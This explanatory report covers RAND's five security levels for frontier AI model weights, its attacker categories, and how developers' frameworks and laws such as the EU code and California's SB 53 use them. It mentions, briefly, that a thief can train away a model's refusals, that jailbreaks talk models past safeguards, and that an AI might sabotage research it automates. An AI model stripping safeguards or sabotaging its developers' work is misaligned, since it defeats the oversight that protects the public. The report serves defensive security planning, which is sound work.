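# Security levels for frontier AI companies: matching protection to the attacker

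## What a security level is and why AI companies are given them

A security level is a grade of protection for an AI model, set by the strongest attacker that a company could probably keep from stealing it. Security levels apply mainly to companies that build frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their day. The best-known scheme comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published in May 2024 by the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. The report pairs five levels, SL1 to SL5, with five categories of attacker, OC1 to OC5, where OC stands for operational capacity. The attackers range from roughly a hobbyist working for a few days to a leading state pursuing one of its highest priorities.

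### What a thief would take

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Copying data out of a system without permission is called exfiltration, and the five security levels concern the exfiltration of weights.

Weights are expensive to make but cheap to use. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The developer also has to gather the training data (more than ten terabytes for GPT-4, according to rumour) and work out the methods. Estimates from the same period put the cost of running a finished model at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief avoids the development costs and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's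 architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but that is a small piece of information, harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from them.

Theft also removes the developer's controls, as Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explains in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A developer can watch how customers use its model and cut off those who misuse it, but it cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove those refusals with further training. Nevo treats Meta's Llama model, which leaked in 2023, as evidence that such refusals do not survive once outsiders have the weights. Llama is a weak precedent for theft, however, because Meta was already giving the weights to nearly anyone who asked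 and planned to release them openly.

Rodriguez raised an obvious doubt: frontier models age fast, so a stolen one may soon be worth little. Nevo's answer was that it depends on the worry. In a race between countries the stolen model does lose value, though it might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. If the worry is that somebody uses the model to do something terrible, a better model appearing a few months later changes nothing, because the old one can still do the harm. (This assumes that nobody has built a defence against that harm in the meantime.)

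Model weights are valuable, but they are among the easier things for an AI company to guard. Most people who work with a model only need to send it text and get text back, so the company can limit them to an interface that doesn't expose the weights. The files are also very large, which makes stealing them easier to notice or block. RAND put frontier models at terabytes of storage in 2024 and expected them to grow. A model's architecture is harder to guard because many engineers need to know it and can remember it. Training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of them. The techniques and design knowledge behind a model are harder still to contain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some of them can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

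The number of people who can read the weights matters because any insider, meaning someone with legitimate access, could steal them. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a chief executive who has 50 employees and is 98 per cent sure of each one that they would never steal the weights. If all 50 can read the weights in full, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or almost two in three. The 98 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation treats the 50 decisions as independent, which they may not be, since one persuasive ideology could turn several people at once. The example still shows how quickly small doubts add up and why it is worth confining staff to an interface.

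A company that sells access to these models cannot protect the weights simply by locking them in a room with no network connection, because customers expect to reach the models online at any hour.

### The five levels

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateur attempts |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunistic efforts |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats |
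| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions |

Nevo and colleagues hedge these definitions, more heavily at the top. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateur attempts. A system at SL4 can likely thwart most operations in its category, but some will succeed. A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations in its category. So even when a company fully meets SL5, its defence against the strongest attackers is plausible rather than likely to work.

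### Outcome and benchmark

People use "level" to mean either an outcome, that attackers of a certain category would probably fail, or what RAND calls a benchmark, a list of measures that experts think a company needs to get that outcome. (This report never uses "benchmark" in its usual AI sense of a test of what a model can do.) Each item on the list is roughly what security professionals call a control, a single required safeguard like those catalogued in the US standard NIST SP 800-53. For example, the SL1 list includes multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and the SL3 list includes a programme for detecting insider threats.

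A company can implement every measure on the list and still not achieve the intended protection. Nevo and colleagues present each benchmark as an estimate of the minimum, and that estimate may be too low. The measures also have to cover every route to the weights, because securing one route does not protect another. RAND gives the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive security that has left an additional, less secure copy of the weights somewhere, which a thief could take. Attackers can also use zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. A company cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported to it, and must therefore arrange its defences so that one such flaw does not give an attacker access to everything. Whether it has done this well enough is a matter of judgement.

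The experts whom RAND consulted largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about whether the measures listed for higher levels would achieve their intended outcomes. RAND reports that some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would make the expensive additions at SL4 and SL5 unnecessary. Others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to OC5 operations, in which case a company could do everything on the SL5 list and still not achieve the intended outcome.

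A company might also reach the outcome by means that are not on the list. RAND accepts that the best arrangement for a particular company may differ from the benchmark. The list is therefore useful mainly as a warning, since a company that repeatedly falls short of it, with nothing equivalent in place, probably lacks the protection too.

At least one developer has stated in writing which of the two meanings it intends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's promise of security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels. A footnote to the company's policy explains that the alignment is with "the security goals and principles in the RAND framework, rather than the benchmarks". The evaluation reasonably calls the promise's wording vague. Adopting only the goals leaves the company free to choose better measures than RAND's. But outsiders can't check the promise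 against RAND's list, so they would need other evidence that the attackers in question would fail.

### Why fixed levels at all

RAND defined security levels even though general frameworks for computer security had been moving away from them. The best-known example is the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which guides each organisation in setting its own requirements. This has clear advantages, because a hospital and a bank face different attackers and run different systems, and people inside each know things about it that no outside author could. NIST has kept to this approach for AI. Its draft profile recommends outcomes and points to reference material but doesn't give specific instructions for reaching those outcomes, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial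 Intelligence*.

Nevo and colleagues worry that organisations left to themselves can reach very different ideas of what robust security requires. They consider this reasonable, perhaps even beneficial, when a company is mostly responsible for its own economic health. A company that guards its recipes badly bears the loss itself. But a stolen frontier model might hurt people who never dealt with the company, so outsiders need some way to see how its security team understands the threat. The case for fixed levels therefore depends on the claim that theft could harm the public. Someone who sees model weights as ordinary trade secrets has little reason to prefer RAND's approach to NIST's.

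VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports a statement that OpenAI made in October 2023, before the security levels existed in their final form. The company said that it was continuing to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, and that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft. This may well have been true and sensible, but a legislator reading it could not tell whether the safeguards would stop a criminal gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service. If a company claims to have reached SL3, the legislator at least knows which attackers it says it can stop, and others can dispute the claim.

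Developers had also begun to need such a scale themselves. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, which tie what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. Such policies often described security in terms of the attackers the company should keep out. According to Nevo and colleagues, none yet contained a concrete plan for keeping those attackers out, and the benchmarks were an attempt to supply a rough one.

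Fixed lists have precedents in narrower fields where the systems resemble each other, such as ISA/IEC 62443 for industrial control systems and FIPS 140-3 for cryptographic hardware and software. Nevo and colleagues place their benchmarks closer to these than to the NIST framework. They warn that a company can follow every instruction in an overly flexible framework and remain insecure, because the instructions aren't concrete. But if the framework is too prescriptive, the company's attention shifts from its actual weaknesses to a list that someone else wrote.

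RAND handled the second danger by giving its lists of benchmarks no official force. It describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says security teams should use them to inform their own decisions. RAND also did not settle which models belong at which level. A company or government has to judge that separately, based on what a model can do and whether others can already get the same abilities elsewhere.

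### How RAND produced the scheme

According to VentureBeat, RAND's 2023 interim report identified about 40 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, such as stealing a password or bribing an employee. The final report lists 38. It was out by 30 May 2024, the date of RAND's policy newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure*.

The main source for the final report was a set of interviews with 32 experts (the concluding chapter, oddly, counts 31). RAND breaks them down as follows:

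- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at such companies before
- 6 government security specialists
- 6 prominent people from the security industry
- 2 specialists in insider threats

More than half had worked for frontier developers, which presumably helped keep the measures practical. It also means that many of the people advising on the lists of measures came from the firms that would have to pay for them.

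The researchers first defined the categories of attacker. They then collected attack vectors from interviews and from a review of academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage, looking for real cases of each. Next, experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker. The experts saw the provisional scores, objected to those they thought were wrong, and debated some of them in person at workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The researchers disregarded claims that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a certain group could not carry out an attack that such groups had already carried out. Finally, the researchers assigned protective measures to levels. They started by placing each measure at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the vector it protects against, then adjusted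 the results through further rounds of consultation.

None of these steps involved building a system to one of the benchmarks and then attacking it. Judgments about which attackers a list of measures would stop are informed professional opinion, though many of the individual attack methods are backed by real incidents. RAND acknowledges this, and adds that including a recommendation in the report does not mean every expert supported it.

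Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, took the name and goal of the highest level from RAND's framework. Two months later, in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the framework to the knowledge behind models and gave that knowledge its own five levels.

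## Defining the attacker: five categories on one scale

Nevo and colleagues define their five categories of attacker by number of people, skill, time, budget, existing infrastructure and whether the attackers start with access to the company. They do this because a promise to stop "criminals" or "foreign states" is hard to test, since some criminals work alone for a weekend and no state puts the same effort into every target.

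| Category | People and skill | Time | Budget | Existing infrastructure | Access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None |
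| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure | None |
| OC3: insider threats | Far less expertise than a syndicate | No figure | Far less than a syndicate | No figure | Significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in fields such as cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Not specified |
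| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built over decades, plus the same state resources | Developed over decades |

An operation fits a category if it is roughly comparable to that row's description or weaker. It can therefore fit several categories, and the sensible reading is to place it in the lowest of them.

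The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, but only tenfold at the other two steps. Two specialists who spend three months and $100,000 on a theft are well beyond OC2 but well short of a full OC3 operation. They count as OC3, and a company that can stop only OC2 operations might not stop them. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum and advises readers to choose the one closest to the threat they have in mind, then adjust their defences for any differences.

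Even an OC1 operation could afford the $180 USB cable that Nevo and colleagues say can give an attacker full remote control of a device. They also report that a single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the platform. An OC2 attacker could buy one of the cheapest with its entire budget. An OC3 group could not afford the most expensive, but an OC4 operation could buy several of those.

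### Operations rather than organisations

The categories classify operations, so the same attacker can appear in several of them. A well-known criminal group that spends months on one company is running an OC3 operation. A low-priority attempt by the same group on another company is OC2. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude attack to everybody is running only an OC1 operation.

States move between categories in the same way. According to Nevo and colleagues, the most capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest priorities. At the ceiling for OC4, 100 operations would occupy 10,000 people for a year and cost $1 billion, which seems within reach of a large state. Nevo and colleagues cite a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and testimony in which the director of the FBI implied that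 China has more than 175,000 hackers. Neither number measures the size of a typical operation.

Far fewer attackers can operate at OC5. Nevo and colleagues also cite an allegation that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A single operation at the maximum OC5 budget would use up more than a year of that spending. The OC5 figures are hard to check because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

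Because the categories describe operations, a security level gives the odds for one attempt and does not guarantee that a particular attacker will never succeed. Suppose an SL4 system defeats nine in ten OC4 operations, an invented figure consistent with RAND's "most". If seven such operations target the company and their chances of success are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is slightly more than half. A state that can run 100 such operations a year has the capacity to target the same company repeatedly.

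RAND's titles for the categories are only examples, and the definition overrides the title wherever they disagree. Ten professionals hired by a rival firm to steal secrets are neither a crime syndicate nor insiders, but they count as OC3 because they match its description. This rule is useful because it may be impossible to settle whether a group with loose government ties is "state-sponsored", but a security team can at least estimate the group's size and tools.

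Each category by definition includes the capabilities of all those below it, so a company that claims to withstand OC4 also claims to withstand insiders, syndicates and amateurs.

### Three attackers on the scale

RAND's feasibility scores help show what the categories mean in practice. They rate from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation is to carry out a given attack on an average technology company with only basic security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, though the attacker may still be far from obtaining them.

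OC2 is defined, almost word for word, as a lone professional who is good at breaking into computers, has a few weeks and $10,000 to spend, and knows nobody at the company. This attacker has a good chance of tricking an employee into giving up access (a score of 4), a poor chance of finding and using a zero-day (2) and very little chance of bribing anyone (1). If the same person works with nine colleagues for several months, the operation becomes OC3, and the scores for zero-days and bribery both rise to 4.

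RAND puts a senior researcher with legitimate access in OC3 because she can already reach things that an outsider would spend months trying to reach. She would otherwise be in OC1, because she is one person who may have no money to spend on the theft and may know little about hacking.

Her category changes if she is working for someone else. A researcher who takes a bribe from a foreign intelligence service becomes part of that service's operation, which is probably OC4 or OC5. A service might also get its own candidate hired, which RAND scores at 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. The company may see the same behaviour in each case and be unable to tell which category it faces.

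Some people with access fit neither half of OC3. An engineer at a cloud provider that hosts the weights may be able to reach the machines they run on, but is not "within the organization", RAND's phrase for insiders. The engineer also doesn't match RAND's outside attackers, who start with no access. A company that says it can withstand insiders should therefore say whose employees it means.

The last case is a state service on a routine job. With 100 people, a year and $10 million, it matches OC4. If the service assigns only five officers for three months and gives them $200,000, it is running a fairly small OC3 operation by headcount, time and money. But the officers still have the state's existing tools, which may include a stock of zero-days and the ability to intercept communications. Nevo and colleagues note that states build such capabilities once and use them many times, so each additional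 attack costs far less than developing the capabilities from scratch.

The definitions give no rule for cases where the columns indicate different categories. OC4 seems the better category for the five officers, because the company has to withstand their tools even if few people use them. The score for direct access to zero-days at scale is 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4. Headcount may also become a worse guide to strength as AI lets a small team do the work of a larger one.

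### An older scheme that uses the same letters

Industrial engineers were grading defences by attacker long before RAND did so for AI. ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, is developed jointly by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the ISA99 committee. It has four security levels, labelled SL1 to SL4 much like RAND's. The IEC explains that the levels match countermeasures to the strength of a potential adversary. The part of the series that sets out the requirements is meant to provide a common minimum set for progressively stricter levels (IEC, 2013). RAND's benchmarks follow much the same idea.

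The industrial scheme describes the attacker by means, resources, skill and motivation. A summary by a manufacturer of industrial equipment, Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, sets them out roughly as follows:

| Industrial level | Means | Resources | Skill | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Unintentional | An individual | None | None; the person makes a mistake |
| SL2 | Simple | Low: an isolated individual | Generic | Low |
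| SL3 | A sophisticated attack | Moderate: a hacker group | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate |
| SL4 | A sophisticated campaign | Extended: teams from several disciplines | Specific to industrial systems | High |

These descriptions contain no figures, so readers have to decide for themselves what counts as "moderate" resources, and they don't all agree. Schneider Electric lists cybercrime at SL2, while OT Security Notes (2026), a set of notes from the university LMU, puts organised crime at SL3. The two may be describing different kinds of criminals, but a word like "moderate" is too vague to show whether they are. RAND's figures of ten people and $1 million may be wrong, but they are specific enough to dispute.

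RAND has no separate column for motivation but still accounts for it. An operation reaches OC5 partly because a state has made it a top priority. The feasibility scores also reflect whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of an attack.

A more important difference is that RAND's scheme would give the whole system a single level, while the industrial scheme can rate each basic security requirement separately. IEC explains that the security level of a zone, a group of assets with similar risk, is a list of seven values. Each value covers one requirement, such as controlling who can log in, keeping data confidential or keeping the system available. A zone where confidentiality hardly matters might be rated (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), where the fourth value is for confidentiality.

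Some industrial companies no longer grade by attacker. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* points out that attacker-based levels make it hard to compare a cyber risk with the other risks a company pays to prevent. Many corporations grade by consequence instead, with the lowest level covering events no worse than a nuisance alarm. The same criticism applies to RAND's levels, because they don't estimate the harm a theft would do.

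The shared abbreviation can cause confusion. In the industrial standard, SL4 is the highest level and is meant for attackers such as nation states. RAND's SL4 is only the second highest and does not cover the operations that those states care about most. One data centre might use both scales, with an industrial SL for its cooling controls and a RAND SL for the model weights, and someone who knew one rating could infer little about the other. In their 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, to distinguish them from their new ISL1 to ISL5, for algorithmic insights. The new names also happen to avoid the clash with the industrial standard, though plain "SL" remains common in discussions of AI.

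### Can one scale rank attackers who differ in kind?

RAND's scale assumes that a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can, and more. This is plausible for most of OC1 to OC5, where the main change is that more people work for longer with better tools. It is much less plausible for OC3, which includes both syndicates and insiders, because neither can do everything the other can. A syndicate has skill, tools and money but lacks the access an insider starts with, while the insider may have none of the syndicate's resources.

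The feasibility scores obscure this difference because Nevo and colleagues score each category by whichever of its members is most capable of the attack in question. The OC3 column may therefore use a syndicate's score for finding zero-days and an insider's score for getting physical access to a sensitive machine, though few real OC3 attackers would have both strengths. So individual attackers may not fit a single scale, even though the score never falls from one category to the next across all 38 attack vectors.

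OC4 has a milder version of the problem. By definition it includes everything in OC3, including an insider's access. A disgruntled researcher already has that access, but a real state service has to obtain it by bribery, blackmail or getting someone hired, and it may fail.

Nevo and colleagues at RAND acknowledge that OC3 is more diverse than the other categories, but they keep it together because they judge that robust defence against insiders takes about as much investment as robust defence against syndicates. The measures only partly overlap, so the SL3 benchmark includes every measure needed against either group.

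This is a good answer for a company that intends to implement the whole list, because it is preparing for both insiders and syndicates and does not need to know which is "stronger". Overestimating the attacker's access is also a fairly safe mistake when deciding what to build. However, the reply changes what the scale measures. An attacker moves from OC1 to OC2 by having more skill, time and money, but an insider is in OC3 because of what it costs to stop them. Nevo and colleagues give no cost estimates for the two groups to support this comparison, and it may not hold for every company. A start-up where 30 people handle the weights and a large firm where three do would probably pay very different amounts to control insiders, even if they paid similar amounts to keep syndicates out.

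The union also gives a company no way to describe partial success. A company that could keep out most crime syndicates but not its own senior researchers would not have reached SL3, but calling it SL2 would understate its protection against outsiders.

Anthropic did something close to this in May 2025, when it amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The change excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the attackers covered by the ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic had defined for itself. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended policy counted an insider as sophisticated if they had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore probably did not cover the senior researcher described earlier, although it did cover organised cybercrime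 groups. This separated the two halves of OC3, and RAND's scale has no number for protection against only one of them.

The order of the levels can also mislead. Nevo and colleagues warn that SL2 does not cover insiders, and that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The remaining threats therefore include an employee with a grudge, who may need no budget at all, but someone who sees "2 out of 5" could easily assume that they all come from large, expensive operations.

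The industrial standard's seven values would not solve this by themselves, because they describe parts of the defence and each uses the same four grades of attacker. Reporting separate results for outsiders and insiders would be more direct, but it would lose some of the simplicity RAND wanted. Developers and governments need an ordered scale if they are to demand more security as models become more capable. A company can keep the single scale for planning and still publish the exceptions. When it claims to stop OC3 attackers, it should say which insiders the claim covers, and readers should be wary if it does not.

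### When the attacker is the local government

In most of the analysis behind RAND's scale, Nevo and colleagues also assume that a foreign nation is trying to copy the weights in secret. They warn that protecting the weights will be significantly harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic cyber or physical operations.

A government acting at home has options that a foreign government could not gain with more people and money. It may be able to order the company to hand over the weights, send police into the building or threaten to arrest employees who refuse. It may not need to hide what it is doing. RAND gives an armed break-in a feasibility score of only 2 for OC4, and a military takeover a score of 1 for OC4 and 2 for OC5. Those scores presumably reflect the risk of using force in another country, so they are little help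 to a company whose own government is the threat.

The problem is worst at the top of the scale. Nevo and colleagues expect that a company will probably need help from the national security community, which is part of its own government, to put all the SL5 measures in place. Relying on that help might make the company more exposed to its own government's intelligence services, even as it becomes better protected against every foreign one.

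RAND's warning is about where a company is based, but the same reasoning applies to where it keeps the weights. If a company runs its model in a data centre abroad, the government there is also acting on its own territory. Two companies with identical defences could therefore face quite different risks from the same state if only one of them runs its model inside that state's borders.

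## Deciding which level a model needs

RAND left companies and governments to decide which level each model needs. They have to judge what the model can do, who would want a copy and how much harm a theft would do. In 2024 RAND called the assessment of such large-scale risks "a nascent field". It suggested that companies might eventually match security measures to each model's assessed risk, or apply them by default to potentially risky models that nobody had assessed yet. It excluded models whose weights are not critical to protect. These include models whose weights have already been published, because guarding the developer's own copy then achieves nothing.

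### From capability to level

The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Establish what harm someone could do with a stolen copy that they could not do with models already available.
2. Work out who could do that harm. Some uses need a small laboratory, while others need a data centre.
3. Work out who could steal the weights, including thieves who would sell or publish them.
4. Weigh the harm against the cost of preventing the theft.
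5. Choose the lowest level that covers the thieves worth stopping.

The fourth step amounts to a simple inequality. A higher level is worth its cost if

(p₁ − p₂) × H > C

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of theft at the lower and higher levels, H is the harm from a theft and C is the extra cost of the higher level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving from SL3 to SL4 cuts the chance of theft from 40 to 15 per cent, and that a theft would do $20 billion of harm. The move is then worth up to $5 billion. If only $1 billion of the harm would fall on the company, the move is worth at most $250 million to its shareholders. A company that counts only its own losses may therefore choose too low a level. Nobody has a reliable figure for H when the harm is a pandemic, so in practice developers make the comparison in words.

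Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) considers models that would help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a biological weapon. A state with its own weapons programme would probably gain little from help at that level, and most of these novices would be poor at stealing a model. Google DeepMind makes much the same argument about novices' ability to steal a model in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). It expects the people who gain most from such a model to have low to medium resources, and doubts that they could mount a theft at the level of OC3. It recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds further measures to SL2.

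But the people who use stolen weights may not be the ones who stole them. A criminal gang could demand a ransom and publish the weights when the company refused to pay, or an employee could post them online out of conviction. Either way, any novice could get a copy. Google DeepMind accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. The security level should therefore depend on who might plausibly release the weights, even if the eventual users couldn't have stolen them.

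A model that could automate AI research would mainly attract thieves from states and rival developers, because exploiting it would take a great deal of computing power. Google DeepMind warns that such a thief might reach much more powerful capabilities in a short time, and recommends SL4. Anthropic also recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for this case.

SL4 looks too low by the reasoning above. Anthropic's threshold concerns research that could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power, and a state might well make stealing a model capable of it one of its top priorities. That would be an OC5 operation, which SL4 is not meant to withstand. Anthropic's own goal is that theft should not make users backed by top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Both companies may doubt that SL5 is achievable soon or think it would cost too much. Those are reasons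 to accept a risk, but they don't show that SL4 would stop the likely thief.

Google DeepMind openly accepts such a gap for models that greatly help with cyberattacks. It says well-resourced states might want these models but recommends only level 2+, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm and stronger security would slow innovation. It gives a similar reason for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, where the harm would develop more slowly. So the company only partly matches its levels to attackers, and the fourth step can override the third.

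### What companies have promised

METR, a research organisation that studies risks from AI, lists twelve developers with frontier safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic and OpenAI published policies of this kind in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the ideal as an if-then rule, in which a measure of protection must reach one threshold if a measure of risk crosses another. It scored the twelve frameworks on this and 64 other criteria, and the median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 per cent, for the policy it had before its 2026 rewrite.

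Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Its ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and broad, untargeted attacks by states. It excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic and, after the May 2025 amendment, sophisticated or state-compromised insiders.

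Anthropic explained in its changelog why it narrowed the standard. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of talking a model past its safeguards) than from theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, its concern was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft. The point about jailbreaks is fair, though a single insider could still publish the weights. The argument about research is weaker, since Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for models that accelerate AI development because a thief could use them to build stronger ones.

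Anthropic made a much larger change with version 3.0 in February 2026. Under the old policy, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. GovAI reports that Anthropic now thinks some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

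SL4 appears only among the recommendations. For automated research, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, log all critical AI development and publish reports on its progress, but it does not promise to reach any particular level. Anthropic says it found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to state what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument must address. This resembles choosing outcomes over benchmarks, although Anthropic no longer promises to achieve the outcome.

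Anthropic also makes two stronger commitments, both conditional. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a model capable of automating AI research, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay its work to develop one for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies when one careless competitor is close behind, which seems at least as likely as the other two situations.

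Later versions mostly refined the thresholds. Version 3.3, in May 2026, revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in July, made clear that AI would not cross the research threshold merely by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Progress has to double, and AI has to be a plausible cause of much of the increase. "Double" here means two years' progress in one. If models normally become nine times better in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, then doubled progress means 9 × 9, or 81 times. (Anthropic would also count the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.)

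Google DeepMind has attached security levels to its thresholds since February 2025. Level 2+ is a confusing addition because it addresses insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, who are roughly the OC3 attackers that SL3 is supposed to stop. The two levels therefore seem to differ in their measures, such as preventing any one person from getting access alone, even though Google DeepMind adopts only RAND's goals, not its benchmarks.

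Google DeepMind can also proceed without reaching the recommended level if it judges its security adequate for another reason. One reason it gives is that its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If every company relied on that exception, none would have to improve. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomes level 2+ but objects that the company still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

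Other developers have published less that outsiders can compare. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs security controls that meet OpenAI's own standard, and at Critical the company would halt development until it had specified stronger controls. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 limits access to high-risk models and promises to protect them against theft, but for the most dangerous models it promises this only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 names the attacker it promises to protect against, a motivated non-state actor, but doesn't link that promise to a capability threshold. The table uses these 2025 versions, which the three companies may have revised since.

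| Company | Trigger | Attacker covered | Named level | Binding if the company acts alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Opportunistic thieves | Anthropic's own ASL-3 | Planned regardless of rivals, but with no guarantee of success |
| Anthropic | Replaces scarce experts in making novel weapons | Well-resourced groups | Roughly SL4 | No; alone, it plans at least ASL-3 |
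| Anthropic | Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Users backed by top-tier states; insiders up to the chief executive | Roughly SL4 | No, apart from the two conditional commitments |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | 2+ | No; a recommendation with exceptions |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially accelerates AI progress | OC3, by implication | SL3 | No; same exceptions |
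| Google DeepMind | Automates the work of any of its AI research teams | OC4, by implication | SL4 | No; the whole field must adopt it |
| OpenAI (2025) | High or Critical capability | None named | None from RAND | Yes, but it may adjust if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards |
| Meta (2025) | High or critical risk | None named | None | Yes, but limited by practicability at the top |
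| xAI (2025) | None; a general promise | Motivated non-state actor | None | Yes, as stated |

"Binding" here means only that the company's promise does not depend on its rivals. All of these are corporate policies, and each company can change its own.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code, published in July 2025, requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will likely be able to do later.

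This is close to RAND's approach, but the code does not grade attackers by people, time or money, so two companies could both promise to stop "non-state external threats" while one prepared for a lone professional and the other for a syndicate. The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Stealing such a model would add little to what the thief could already get.

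California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". That phrase covers every attacker but doesn't specify how capable an attacker the company must withstand. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may encourage vague promises, because the state can more easily enforce a commitment to a specific, demanding security level than a promise of "appropriate" security.

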